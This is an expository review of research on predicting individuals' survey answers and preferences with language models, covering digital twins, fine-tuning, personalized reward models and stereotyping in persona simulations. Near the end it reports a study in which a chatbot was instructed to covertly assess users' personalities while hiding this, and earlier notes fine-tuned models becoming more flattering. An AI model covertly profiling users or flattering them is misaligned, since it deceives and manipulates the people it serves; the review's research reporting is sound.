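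To train trees on the interviews, the researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers that summarized its content. These trees were 61.6% accurate, no better than the 62.1% that trees reached with five demographic facts. Opus 5.5 reached 69.4% from the same transcripts. A language model's main advantage over conventional statistics is therefore that it can extract information from text.

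Fine-tuning combined the two advantages and raised the same model's accuracy by 6.2 points. The personal information mattered more, since fine-tuning on demographics alone scored 13 points lower. On questions whose answer options have no natural order, the best fine-tuned model was right 85.7% of the time, almost as often as people repeated their own answers (86.0%).

The gains were less impressive outside the survey. For personality, the fine-tuned model's profile correlation was 0.84, slightly below the prompted model's 0.86. In the economic games, fine-tuning reduced the average error from 0.29 to 0.24, but it did so by making the model predict nearly the same choice for everyone. The version trained on demographics predicted exactly the same choice for everyone and still had an error of only 0.25, so a model can achieve errors this small without distinguishing between individuals. Fine-tuning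 also removed most of the exaggeration of experimental effects, but the model had been trained on other participants' answers in those same experiments.

On the Twin-2K-500 records, the trained predictor had a larger lead. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression for each item to the same records that the twins received:

| Data set | Ridge regression, de-meaned R² | Language model, de-meaned R² |
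|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 15.35% | 5.28% |
| Megastudy | 9.00% | 4.44% |

These scores are equivalent to correlations of 0.39 against 0.23, and 0.30 against 0.21. The language model's errors about item means explain little of the difference, so most of the regression's lead must come from using the cues better. The regression's 15.35% is still only a quarter of the 61.2% that a perfect predictor could reach. Ahn and colleagues present the regression as a measure of how much information the records contain, not as a fair comparison, because the twins had no answers to learn from.

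*Tiered Persona Prompting for Communication Apprehension* (2026), a small study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports predictions of how anxious 241 people felt about speaking in groups. Given one person with low anxiety and one with high anxiety, a trained model based on decision trees ranked them correctly about 72% of the time, and the best language model about 53%. The language model gave too much weight to location and age, while employment and how often people used ride-sharing were more useful cues. All the language models were open models and several were small, so stronger models might weight the cues better.

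### How many other people it takes

A trained predictor needs a fair number of people's answers to be accurate. With 25 people's answers to each question, Park and colleagues' trees were right 57.6% of the time, less often than a predictor that always gave the most common answer. Accuracy rose to 66.9% with 100 people, 69.8% with 200 and 71.2% with 400. About 200 answers per question were enough to match a prompted model that had either the interview or the survey answers.

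Peng and colleagues found a similar number in the Megastudy. A gradient-boosted model with the full records needed about 180 people's answers per outcome to match the twins' correlation. With 650 people, its correlation was higher than the twins' but below 0.29. With demographics alone, its correlation never exceeded 0.18. The twins therefore outperformed the model with full records only when fewer than about 180 people had answered, although Peng and colleagues describe them as outperforming traditional machine learning.

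A pollster who can ask 200 panel members a new question may therefore gain little by using twins to predict the other members' answers. Those 200 answers would also give a good estimate of the average. Twins are more attractive when collecting even 200 answers would be too slow or expensive, or when the records are mostly text.

### When fine-tuning does not transfer

A fine-tuned model would be far more useful if it learned something general about people that also applied to new questions. SocSci210 allows a test of this with its 40 held-out experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning makes the real answers more probable, while preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Ahn and colleagues scored both versions by de-meaned R²:

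| Model | 170 training studies | 40 held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning | 1.50% | 1.77% |

On the training studies, the model with supervised fine-tuning scored five times as high as the untuned model, GPT-4o-mini. On new studies, it scored less than half as high as the untuned model, and preference optimization scored about the same as the untuned model. These comparisons are inexact because GPT-4o-mini is not the model that was fine-tuned. But the supervised model's own score fell from 7.57% on the training studies to 0.73% on new ones, which suggests that most of what it had learned about individuals was specific to the questions it had trained on.

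Ahn and colleagues also examined two fine-tuned twins, which failed in different ways. For the Megastudy, Peng's team had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and used it to predict the new outcomes. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered (the stable, question-specific part of people's deviations) fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. The average error in its estimates of the item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Its predictions varied from person to person about as much as people's real answers do, but these differences matched the real ones less well than before fine-tuning. By Cronbach's formula, a wider spread with a weaker correlation increases the error.

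Toubia's team had lightly fine-tuned the other twin, a version of GPT-4.1-mini, on 500 people's data. The person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. Ahn and colleagues report a more realistic spread only for the Megastudy twin, so only one of the two cases fits the common description of fine-tuning as losing individual accuracy but gaining realistic variety.

New questions may not explain the GPT-4.1-mini result. Its predictions cover 1,557 of the 2,058 participants, which suggests that the researchers trained it on 500 people and tested it on the others, possibly on the same questions. If so, it should have learned the average answer to each question, yet the correlation between its average answers and people's fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The training may have been too light or poorly matched to the task. Fine-tuning can work on familiar questions when the records are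 rich, as Park and colleagues' success shows.

### Personalized reward models

A reward model scores two chatbot replies, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that a person will prefer one to the other:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A shared reward model gives a reply the same score for every user, while a personalized one adds a part that depends on the user, often made of learned dimensions like those in collaborative filtering. The shared model is the baseline, much as the item mean is for survey answers.

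Ordinary collaborative filtering is hard to apply to chatbot replies because people seldom rate the same ones. In PRISM, for example, a public collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, participants wrote their own prompts. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a language model describe each user's likely tastes from past choices, write scoring criteria to fit, and rate the two replies being compared. It can also find users with similar descriptions and average in scores based on their tastes. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether each user would like replies that nobody has rated, then adds only the confident estimates to its training data, treating them as real choices.

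| Study and data | Choices per user | Shared model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | varies | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | varies | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 100 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 150 | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 25 | 80.3% | 83.0% |

The two sets of Chatbot Arena results aren't comparable because Zhang's team used a version of the data filtered for difficult cases in which personal taste should matter. Even on this data, which should favor personalization, three older personalized methods scored 57% to 58%, well below the shared model.

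On Chatbot Arena, averaging 16 ratings based on the user's own tastes gave 73.9% accuracy. Replacing half of them with ratings based on similar users raised accuracy slightly, to 74.9%. Using only ratings based on similar users gave 66.9%, slightly below the shared model.

More choices per user did not reliably help. Going from 100 to 150 choices improved the personalized model for Reddit summaries by only 0.2 points. Eldagla and colleagues, who had found no benefit from personal adjustments, also tested 60 users who were new to their model:

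| Choices from the new user | Shared part only | With personal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The adjustment mostly fitted noise when there were few choices and made almost no difference when there were more. Ma and colleagues' benchmark has only one question per user, and the fine-tuned personalized models reached at most 67.6% on it, behind the best general-purpose model.

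It isn't clear why Xu's team found gains of 6.5 to 7.5 points on Reddit summaries while Eldagla and colleagues found none on chatbot replies. Readers may disagree about summaries in simple, consistent ways, such as how long they should be. The methods also differ, and a personalized model can beat a shared one for reasons unrelated to the user, such as better training. One way to check for this is to predict a user's choices with the adjustment learned for someone else. Eldagla and colleagues tried this on real data, and it made practically no difference. When they planted strong artificial tastes in the PRISM data, about 15 choices per user were enough to raise accuracy from 54% to 83%, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

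They also found an error that had inflated the results of LoRe, an earlier personalized method. Its software stored the preferred reply as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so brackets and quotation marks marked the rejected reply in every pair. When they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

Tests in which people judge the output themselves are rarer. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 choices, and a program then adapted GPT-4o's answers to each volunteer's tastes. The volunteers preferred the adapted answers to ordinary GPT-4o answers 67% of the time. That comparison doesn't show how much of the preference came from personal tastes and how much from tastes that most of the volunteers shared.

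Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *PRISM-X*, bringing back 530 PRISM participants after two years to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a separate component for each participant. Participants preferred these two models to the others, a generic model and one prompted with their profile, but the separate component added only a marginal benefit. Some tastes may have changed in the two years. Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and wordier, which participants rewarded, so part of the models' success may have come from widely shared tastes.

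### Models of individual annotators

Predicting an annotator's ratings involves the same choice between a shared model and a personal one, but it is complicated by differences in how annotators use rating scales. *PEBS* (2026) describes a method that starts from a shared reward model and calibrates its scores separately for each of 1,394 PRISM raters. Some raters had given as few as six ratings, so the method uses shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the group's.

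Suppose ratings average 60 across all raters, raters' true averages have a standard deviation of 10, and a single rater's ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If Denise's six ratings average 80, her own data get a weight of:

10² ÷ (10² + 20² ÷ 6) = 0.6

Her estimated average is therefore 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 72. With 60 ratings, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate about 79. Shrinkage reduces overall error, but it makes people with unusual views appear more ordinary than they are until they have given many ratings. This may be one reason algorithms make larger errors for annotators who often disagree with others.

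Raising all of Denise's predicted ratings doesn't change which of two replies a model expects her to prefer. Predicting that preference depends mostly on the shared model. The shared model in *PEBS* chose correctly in 64.0% of pairs from 278 raters who were not in its training data, close to the 63.3% that Zhang's team reported for a shared model on a filtered version of the same data. How much of the remaining 36% is predictable depends on how often raters would make the same choices again.

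### Questions nobody has answered

The methods differ mainly in the data they need:

| Method | Needed from other people | Needed from the target person | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression or decision trees | A few hundred answers to the item, with matching records | The same kind of record | Can't predict new items; makes poor use of text |
| Collaborative filtering | Ratings of the item and of many others | Ratings of some of the same items | Can't predict new items or people with no ratings |
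| Fine-tuned language model | Answers to the item, with matching records | A record in the form of text | Produces answers to new items, but with no demonstrated gain |
| Personalized reward model | Many choices between replies | Some choices of their own | Often little better than a shared model |
| Prompted language model | None | A record closely related to the item | Has to guess the item mean and the weights |

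If no one has answered a question yet, the options are to use a language model or to collect some answers first. The city council could use twins while drafting a proposal, then ask 200 residents about the final wording and train a model on their answers to predict everyone else's.

Decisions for unconscious patients fall in between. Researchers could ask thousands of healthy people about common situations, such as resuscitation after a severe stroke, and train a predictor on their answers. But an actual patient may have a combination of illnesses that no survey described. The predictor would then have to treat the case as one of the surveyed situations, and its accuracy on those would not reliably indicate its accuracy for this patient.

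## What inference from group membership adds and distorts

Stereotype-based inference is predicting a person's answer from beliefs about their group. Hospital staff with no record of an unconscious stranger's opinions, for example, could still guess them from the patient's sex and estimated age. The differences between groups limit the accuracy of such guesses, and on most questions these differences are much smaller than those between members of the same group.

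### How much a group reveals

Suppose half the people in Denise's town own their homes and half rent. On a question about property taxes, owners score half a standard deviation higher on average, where the standard deviation measures the spread within each group. The owners' average is then 0.25 above the town's and the renters' average is 0.25 below it. The difference between groups contributes 0.25² = 0.0625 to the variance of the answers, and the differences within groups contribute 1:

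share explained by group = 0.0625 ÷ (0.0625 + 1) ≈ 5.9%

correlation between group averages and individual answers = √0.059 ≈ 0.24

Suppose a survey has equal numbers of homeowners and renters, and the homeowners' average answer is half a standard deviation higher. A predictor that knows only each person's group and the two group averages can reach a correlation of at most 0.24 with people's actual answers. If answers in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random homeowner scores higher than a random renter only about 64% of the time. If group membership explains 10% of the variance, the best possible correlation is √0.10 ≈ 0.32, and the typical error is only 5% smaller than if the predictor gave everyone the overall average.

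Some of the 90% that group membership doesn't explain is noise that no predictor could capture. If the answers have a reliability of 0.64, group membership explains about 16% of the stable part, which still leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

On many tasks, even several group memberships together explain less than 10% of the variance in people's judgments. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) fitted regressions to ten sets of ratings of texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Facts about the annotators, mostly attributes such as age, sex and race, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. By contrast, facts that included political attitudes explained 72% of the variance in Americans' choice of president in 2012.

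Adding such facts to a prompt helped only modestly. When the prompt described the annotator, GPT-4's predictions explained slightly less of the variation in ratings on three of four datasets and slightly more on the fourth. On election survey questions, the best model captured 81% of the variance that a regression on the same facts could explain. But where the facts explained under 10% of the variance, the models often captured almost nothing. Hu and Collier tested models from 2023, and their regressions ignored combinations of attributes, so the true limits are somewhat higher.

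A later study suggests that weak prompting was not the main problem. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings. Fine-tuning on individual annotators' ratings improved the predictions by a relatively large margin.

### When people use stereotypes

When a judge knows nothing else about someone, even a weak group difference is worth using if the judge's belief about it is roughly right. Once the judge also has information about the particular person, called individuating information, the prediction should combine the two. Suppose Republicans average 2.6 on the income question, while Denise's interview suggests a 4. If interview estimates are typically off by as much as individual Republicans differ from the group's average, the two figures should get equal weight,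 and the best prediction is 3.3. If interview estimates are off by only half as much, the interview figure should get four times the weight, and the best prediction is about 3.7. Group membership should therefore count for less as the evidence about the person improves, but it need not be ignored.

People in experiments also rely mainly on information about the individual when they have it. In *Forming Impressions from Social Information* (1996), the psychologists Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard reviewed studies in which participants judged someone from a group label and a description of the person's behavior. Expressed as correlations, the average effects on the judgments were about 0.19 for the label and 0.69 for the description. However, experimenters usually supply clear descriptions. Kunda and Thagard point out that a stereotype can change how people interpret ambiguous behavior, so that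 the same shove looks violent or playful depending on the person's group. The label then also affects the judgment by changing how people read the description.

Psychologists disagree about how accurate stereotypes are. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (2015), Lee Jussim and colleagues argue that people's beliefs about groups often closely match measured group differences, and that this is among the strongest and most repeatable results in social psychology. (Cronbach used "stereotype accuracy" differently, to mean knowledge of the average answer to each item.) Even researchers who think stereotypes are often accurate accept that beliefs about national character are often wrong and that people exaggerate how far Democrats and Republicans disagree.

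Bian and Cimpian (2017), in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, question what this research measures. They argue that a stereotype such as "women are nurturing" is a general claim about what women are like, not an estimate of a percentage. Someone can estimate the percentage well and still hold a mistaken general belief. The usual score, a correlation, also fails to detect uniform exaggeration. If people believe that every difference between men and women is twice its real size, their beliefs still correlate perfectly with the truth.

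The outcome of this dispute matters less for predicting Denise than it might seem. Even a judge with perfectly accurate beliefs about Republicans as a group could predict any one of them with only low accuracy.

### Wrong beliefs about a group

Language models learn about groups mostly from text. When they predict a person's judgments from group membership, they can be wrong about what the group is like, exaggerate the differences between groups, understate the variety within them, or give a group label more weight than the prompt's information about the person.

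*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models describe groups as their members do or as outsiders do. In a study of 3,200 people covering 16 identities, some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others imitated a member of a group they didn't belong to. Four language models then answered as members of each group. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border."

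One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America. The researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six measures of similarity on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The pattern was weaker for most other groups, and it disappeared when the task was judging whether a message was toxic.

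Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Text seldom includes information about who wrote it, so when a group's name appears, the author may well be someone outside that group. They expect newer models trained the same way to have the same problem, but all four models they tested date from 2023.

A model can also misjudge the differences between groups when its only input is what people wrote. Among the Facebook users in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did, but the gap in GPT-4's ratings was about 0.9. Women also rated themselves clearly more neurotic than men did, but GPT-4's ratings showed no significant difference. The prompts contained only posts, so these errors may have come from differences in how men and women write rather than from assumptions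 about gender.

### Exaggerated differences

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles in the respondents' own answers, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for respondents and up to 67% for the models. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

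These percentages make the models look worse than they are as predictors of individuals. The prompts contained only demographic facts, so only those facts and random variation could make two of a model's answers differ. Even the best possible predictor, given the same facts, would produce answers that demographics explain almost completely.

Comparing the size of the gap between groups is fairer, but the result also depends on how the model answers. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals favor a policy. The best single guess is "favor" for every conservative and "oppose" for every liberal, which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. Chen and colleagues also found that models inflated the gaps between demographic segments by a factor of two to four, and this effect may be part of the reason.

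Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, avoided this problem with two open models by sampling answers from the probabilities the model gave each option. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was still 1.4 to 1.8 times as large as the real one, and 2.2 times as large for GPT-6.1-Sol, a much more capable commercial model. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions at once and with little reasoning, which may have made each simulated person more consistently partisan.

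A simple formula gives the cost of such exaggeration for individual predictions. Let k be the predicted gap between groups divided by the real gap. If a predictor ignores groups, its prediction for a group misses by the group's whole distance from the overall average. If it exaggerates, the prediction misses by k − 1 times that distance. Measured by squared error, and provided the overall average is right:

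share of the benefit kept = 1 − (k − 1)²

If the predicted gap between groups is 1.4 times the real gap, the predictor keeps 84% of the benefit of using groups. At 1.8 times it keeps 36%, and at twice the real gap it keeps none. Beyond that, its predictions would be more accurate if it ignored groups. A model can therefore be right about which group scores higher and still make worse predictions with group information than without it.

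Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the models 17% to 28%. Exaggeration is probably not the only cause of that gap, because a model may also be wrong about the average answer to a question.

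### Too little variety within a group

Simulations that exaggerate differences between groups often also understate the variety within them. In Bang and colleagues' tests, answers within each simulated party varied less than real people's did, with standard deviations 0.41 to 0.91 times as large. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in real people. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only a politically engaged minority consistently follows a party line, but nearly all the simulated citizens resembled that minority.

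Wang and colleagues found the same lack of variety in open answers. When GPT-4 answered 100 times as members of one group, it tended to cover only about three of five possible positions. Its non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, whereas one real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". Penn State describes a similar comparison, in which over 1,500 AI personas used more of the stereotyped language that people apply to minorities than real participants did.

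How researchers ask the question affects the result. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that models overstated the variety of opinion within ideological groups when researchers asked them directly for the spread of opinion in a group. The models may therefore have some information about variety within groups that is lost when they answer as one member at a time.

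Adding randomness is an easy way to make a model's answers more varied, but it doesn't improve predictions about individuals. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until it produced gibberish, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. Bang and colleagues found that added randomness made simulated people contradict themselves. On one open model, the simulated people's answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent over time as human answers.

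Bang and colleagues' method gives each simulated person stable quirks, such as being noticeably more liberal on taxes than most people with the same politics. When the methods were matched at a near-human level of consistency, it reproduced the correlations between opinions better than six others in every test. But it draws the quirks at random, so a simulated Denise might be more liberal than her party on taxes when the real Denise is more conservative. The quirks make the simulated population more realistic but the individual predictions worse, because they are unrelated to how the real people differ.

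### When group labels outweigh personal information

A digital twin is given much more information than a group label, so researchers can test whether it still answers like a typical member of the person's group. Park and colleagues compared each twin's answers with the person's own and with the answers the same model gave from the demographic prompt. Twins built from a self-written paragraph matched the demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than they matched the person. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched the person 3.6 points more often than they matched the demographic prediction.

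In the Megastudy, Peng and colleagues gave the twins long records and still found that their answers leaned strongly toward the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, these answers differed by 0.132 on average from those of twins given only demographics. That is less than they differed from the model's answers without personal data, and about half as much as they differed from the real people's answers.

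Both tests probably overstate stereotyping. The twin and the demographic prediction come from the same model, so they share its default answers, including those unrelated to groups. People's answers also contain noise, so even an excellent twin's predictions will differ from them. And the records in the Megastudy included demographic facts, which should influence the answers to some extent. A more direct test would change only the label, for example by switching Denise's party in an otherwise identical record. A researcher could then measure how much the prediction changes and compare that with how much party still matters among real people with similar records.

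The difference between Park and colleagues' two kinds of twins is more informative, because shared defaults affect both. Their results suggest that relevant personal information can outweigh the group label. The Megastudy twins may have relied on demographics because their records contained little else relevant to the new questions.

### Whose answers are harder to predict

Education is not the only attribute by which the accuracy of Park and colleagues' twins varied. The table gives the gaps between the best- and worst-predicted groups on survey questions, in percentage points:

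| Groups compared | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | not reported |

With the fuller information, the gaps by ideology, education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people repeated their own answers. The exceptions were religious attendance and, for twins built from interviews alone, race. The gap by race for those twins was 3.6 points, compared with 1.8 for twins given only demographics. Gaps by gender never exceeded 0.8 points.

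Peng and colleagues estimated how the Megastudy twins' accuracy varied between groups using a statistical model that considered all 14 demographic questions together, so the twins' higher accuracy for educated people isn't simply due to those people being richer. Without a retest, however, Peng and colleagues can't tell how much of the variation comes from some groups answering less consistently.

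A model can make larger errors for one group than for another and still tell the members of both groups apart equally well. GPT-4 made larger errors for men than for women when it rated Facebook users on three personality traits, but it ranked men against other men about as well as it ranked women against other women. The errors were mainly in the overall level of men's scores, which a developer could correct with a sample of men's self-ratings. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) found few differences between groups when GPT-4 rated 566 people from short chats in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*. They call the result preliminary because the groups were small.

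### Errors that point the same way

A group-based error is more harmful than a random error of the same size because it affects everyone in the group in the same direction. Suppose predictions for 100 renters each miss by about one point at random. Their average will miss by only about 0.1 points. If every prediction is also 0.3 points too low because the model is wrong about renters, the average will stay about 0.3 points too low even if more renters are added.

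The errors are largest for people who differ most from their group. If Republicans average 2.6 on the income question and a model predicts 2.6 for all of them, it misses by 0.4 for a Republican who answers 3 and by 1.4 for Denise. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* similarly reports that performance was about 0.75 for people with common answer patterns on questions where opinions varied little, and fell as answer patterns became rarer. People who differ most from their group would therefore gain the most from a predictor that used information about them as individuals.

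A result in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) partly contradicts this. The paper measured how often 12 models attributed traits to fictional users without enough evidence. The rate was 44.8% for users who fit stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and all 12 models had a higher rate for users who fit. Perhaps a profile that contradicts a stereotype makes the model less likely to apply it. Most of the unsupported claims about both kinds of user were inventions rather than stereotypes.

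Shared errors can also mislead organizations that act on simulated groups. Chen and colleagues had the models identify which segment of the population held an attitude most strongly, as a marketing team might. The models picked the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases, although a wrong pick matters little when the two segments are nearly equal. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives the example of a city whose simulated conservative residents all prefer paper forms. Planners who believed the simulation might cut back online outreach to conservatives, including those who would rather apply online.

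People who check simulations for realism may miss such errors, because a simulation that matches a reviewer's own mistaken picture of a group will look right to that reviewer. Participants in that audit sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones.

### Identity that nobody stated

A user's identity can affect a model's answers even if the user never states it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes conversations in which users never mentioned their age, sex or race but some of the content fitted a stereotype. Using probes to read the models' internal states, as Laubrock did, researchers found no information about the user's identity after neutral conversations. After stereotypical content, the internal states shifted toward groups such as women, teenagers and Hispanic people. Some models' answers also shifted, for instance in a story about the user attending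 a festival from "my culture."

Names and dialect turn out to be weak signals when researchers ask a model directly. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four ways of indicating that a user is Black. The table shows how often two of the models identified the user as Black:

| Cue in the prompt | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
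| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Conversational context | under 2% | under 2% |

A third model, OLMo-2, nearly always answered "White" unless the prompt stated otherwise. These low rates show that a test for bias based on names can give a different result from one based on explicit labels. Names and dialect could still cause harm, because a cue might change a model's answers even when it is too weak for the model to state a race.

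Names can work better than group labels when researchers want to simulate members of a group. When Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", the answers of Black personas often moved closer to what Black participants had written, though they did not fully match. This may be because authors' names appear alongside their own writing more often than the names of their groups do.

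Speech can also give voice assistants clues to a speaker's age and gender. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that speech models that stereotyped less by gender also adapted less to users who had asked for personalized answers. Stating the speaker's identity improved personalization but increased stereotyping. The models did not reliably distinguish requests where gender was relevant from those where it was not, so recognizing speakers more accurately would not be enough for them to personalize answers without stereotyping.

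### Whether more personal data is enough

Giving the model more information about the person removed about half of the distortion from group labels in Park and colleagues' study. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among twins given only demographics, and 0.38 among twins given interviews and survey answers. The added information also raised the spread of the twins' answers from 70% to 87% of the human spread, but the twins still looked more partisan and more alike than the people they represented.

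A longer description doesn't by itself improve predictions. The long Megastudy records explained little about individuals, and Ahn and colleagues found that telling the model to reason step by step didn't improve on that. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that longer persona descriptions made simulated people more alike, and that simple descriptions by age and gender predicted better than detailed customer profiles. Such a profile describes a type of customer, so adding detail to it supplies no facts about any real person.

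Adding detail to a persona can also skew the results. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a Columbia University project page, reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated outcomes more progressive. Park and colleagues' twins, built from what people had said about themselves, had almost no partisan lean, so the source of the detail may matter more than the amount.

Information that comes from the person and bears on the question seems to help. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles improved average accuracy for five of seven models, but only by making people's simulated answers more alike. Real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping, especially where it was worst.

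Collecting such information intrudes on people's privacy. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study covered arrests, health, money and family, but the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Peters and colleagues, by contrast, instructed a chatbot to work out users' personalities while hiding that it was doing so. After 15 messages from each user, its ratings correlated about 0.44 with the users' self-ratings, compared with about 0.12 for a chatbot that only answered requests. Users found the covert assessment as natural and pleasant as a chat with a bot that was simply getting to know them, so they are unlikely to notice it and object.

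Developers can intrude less on a person's privacy by asking a few closely related questions instead of collecting a long record. To predict Denise's view on income differences, an assistant could explain its purpose and, with her permission, ask about her medical bills. It would not need her arrest record or years of her messages, and it would have less reason to infer her view from her party.
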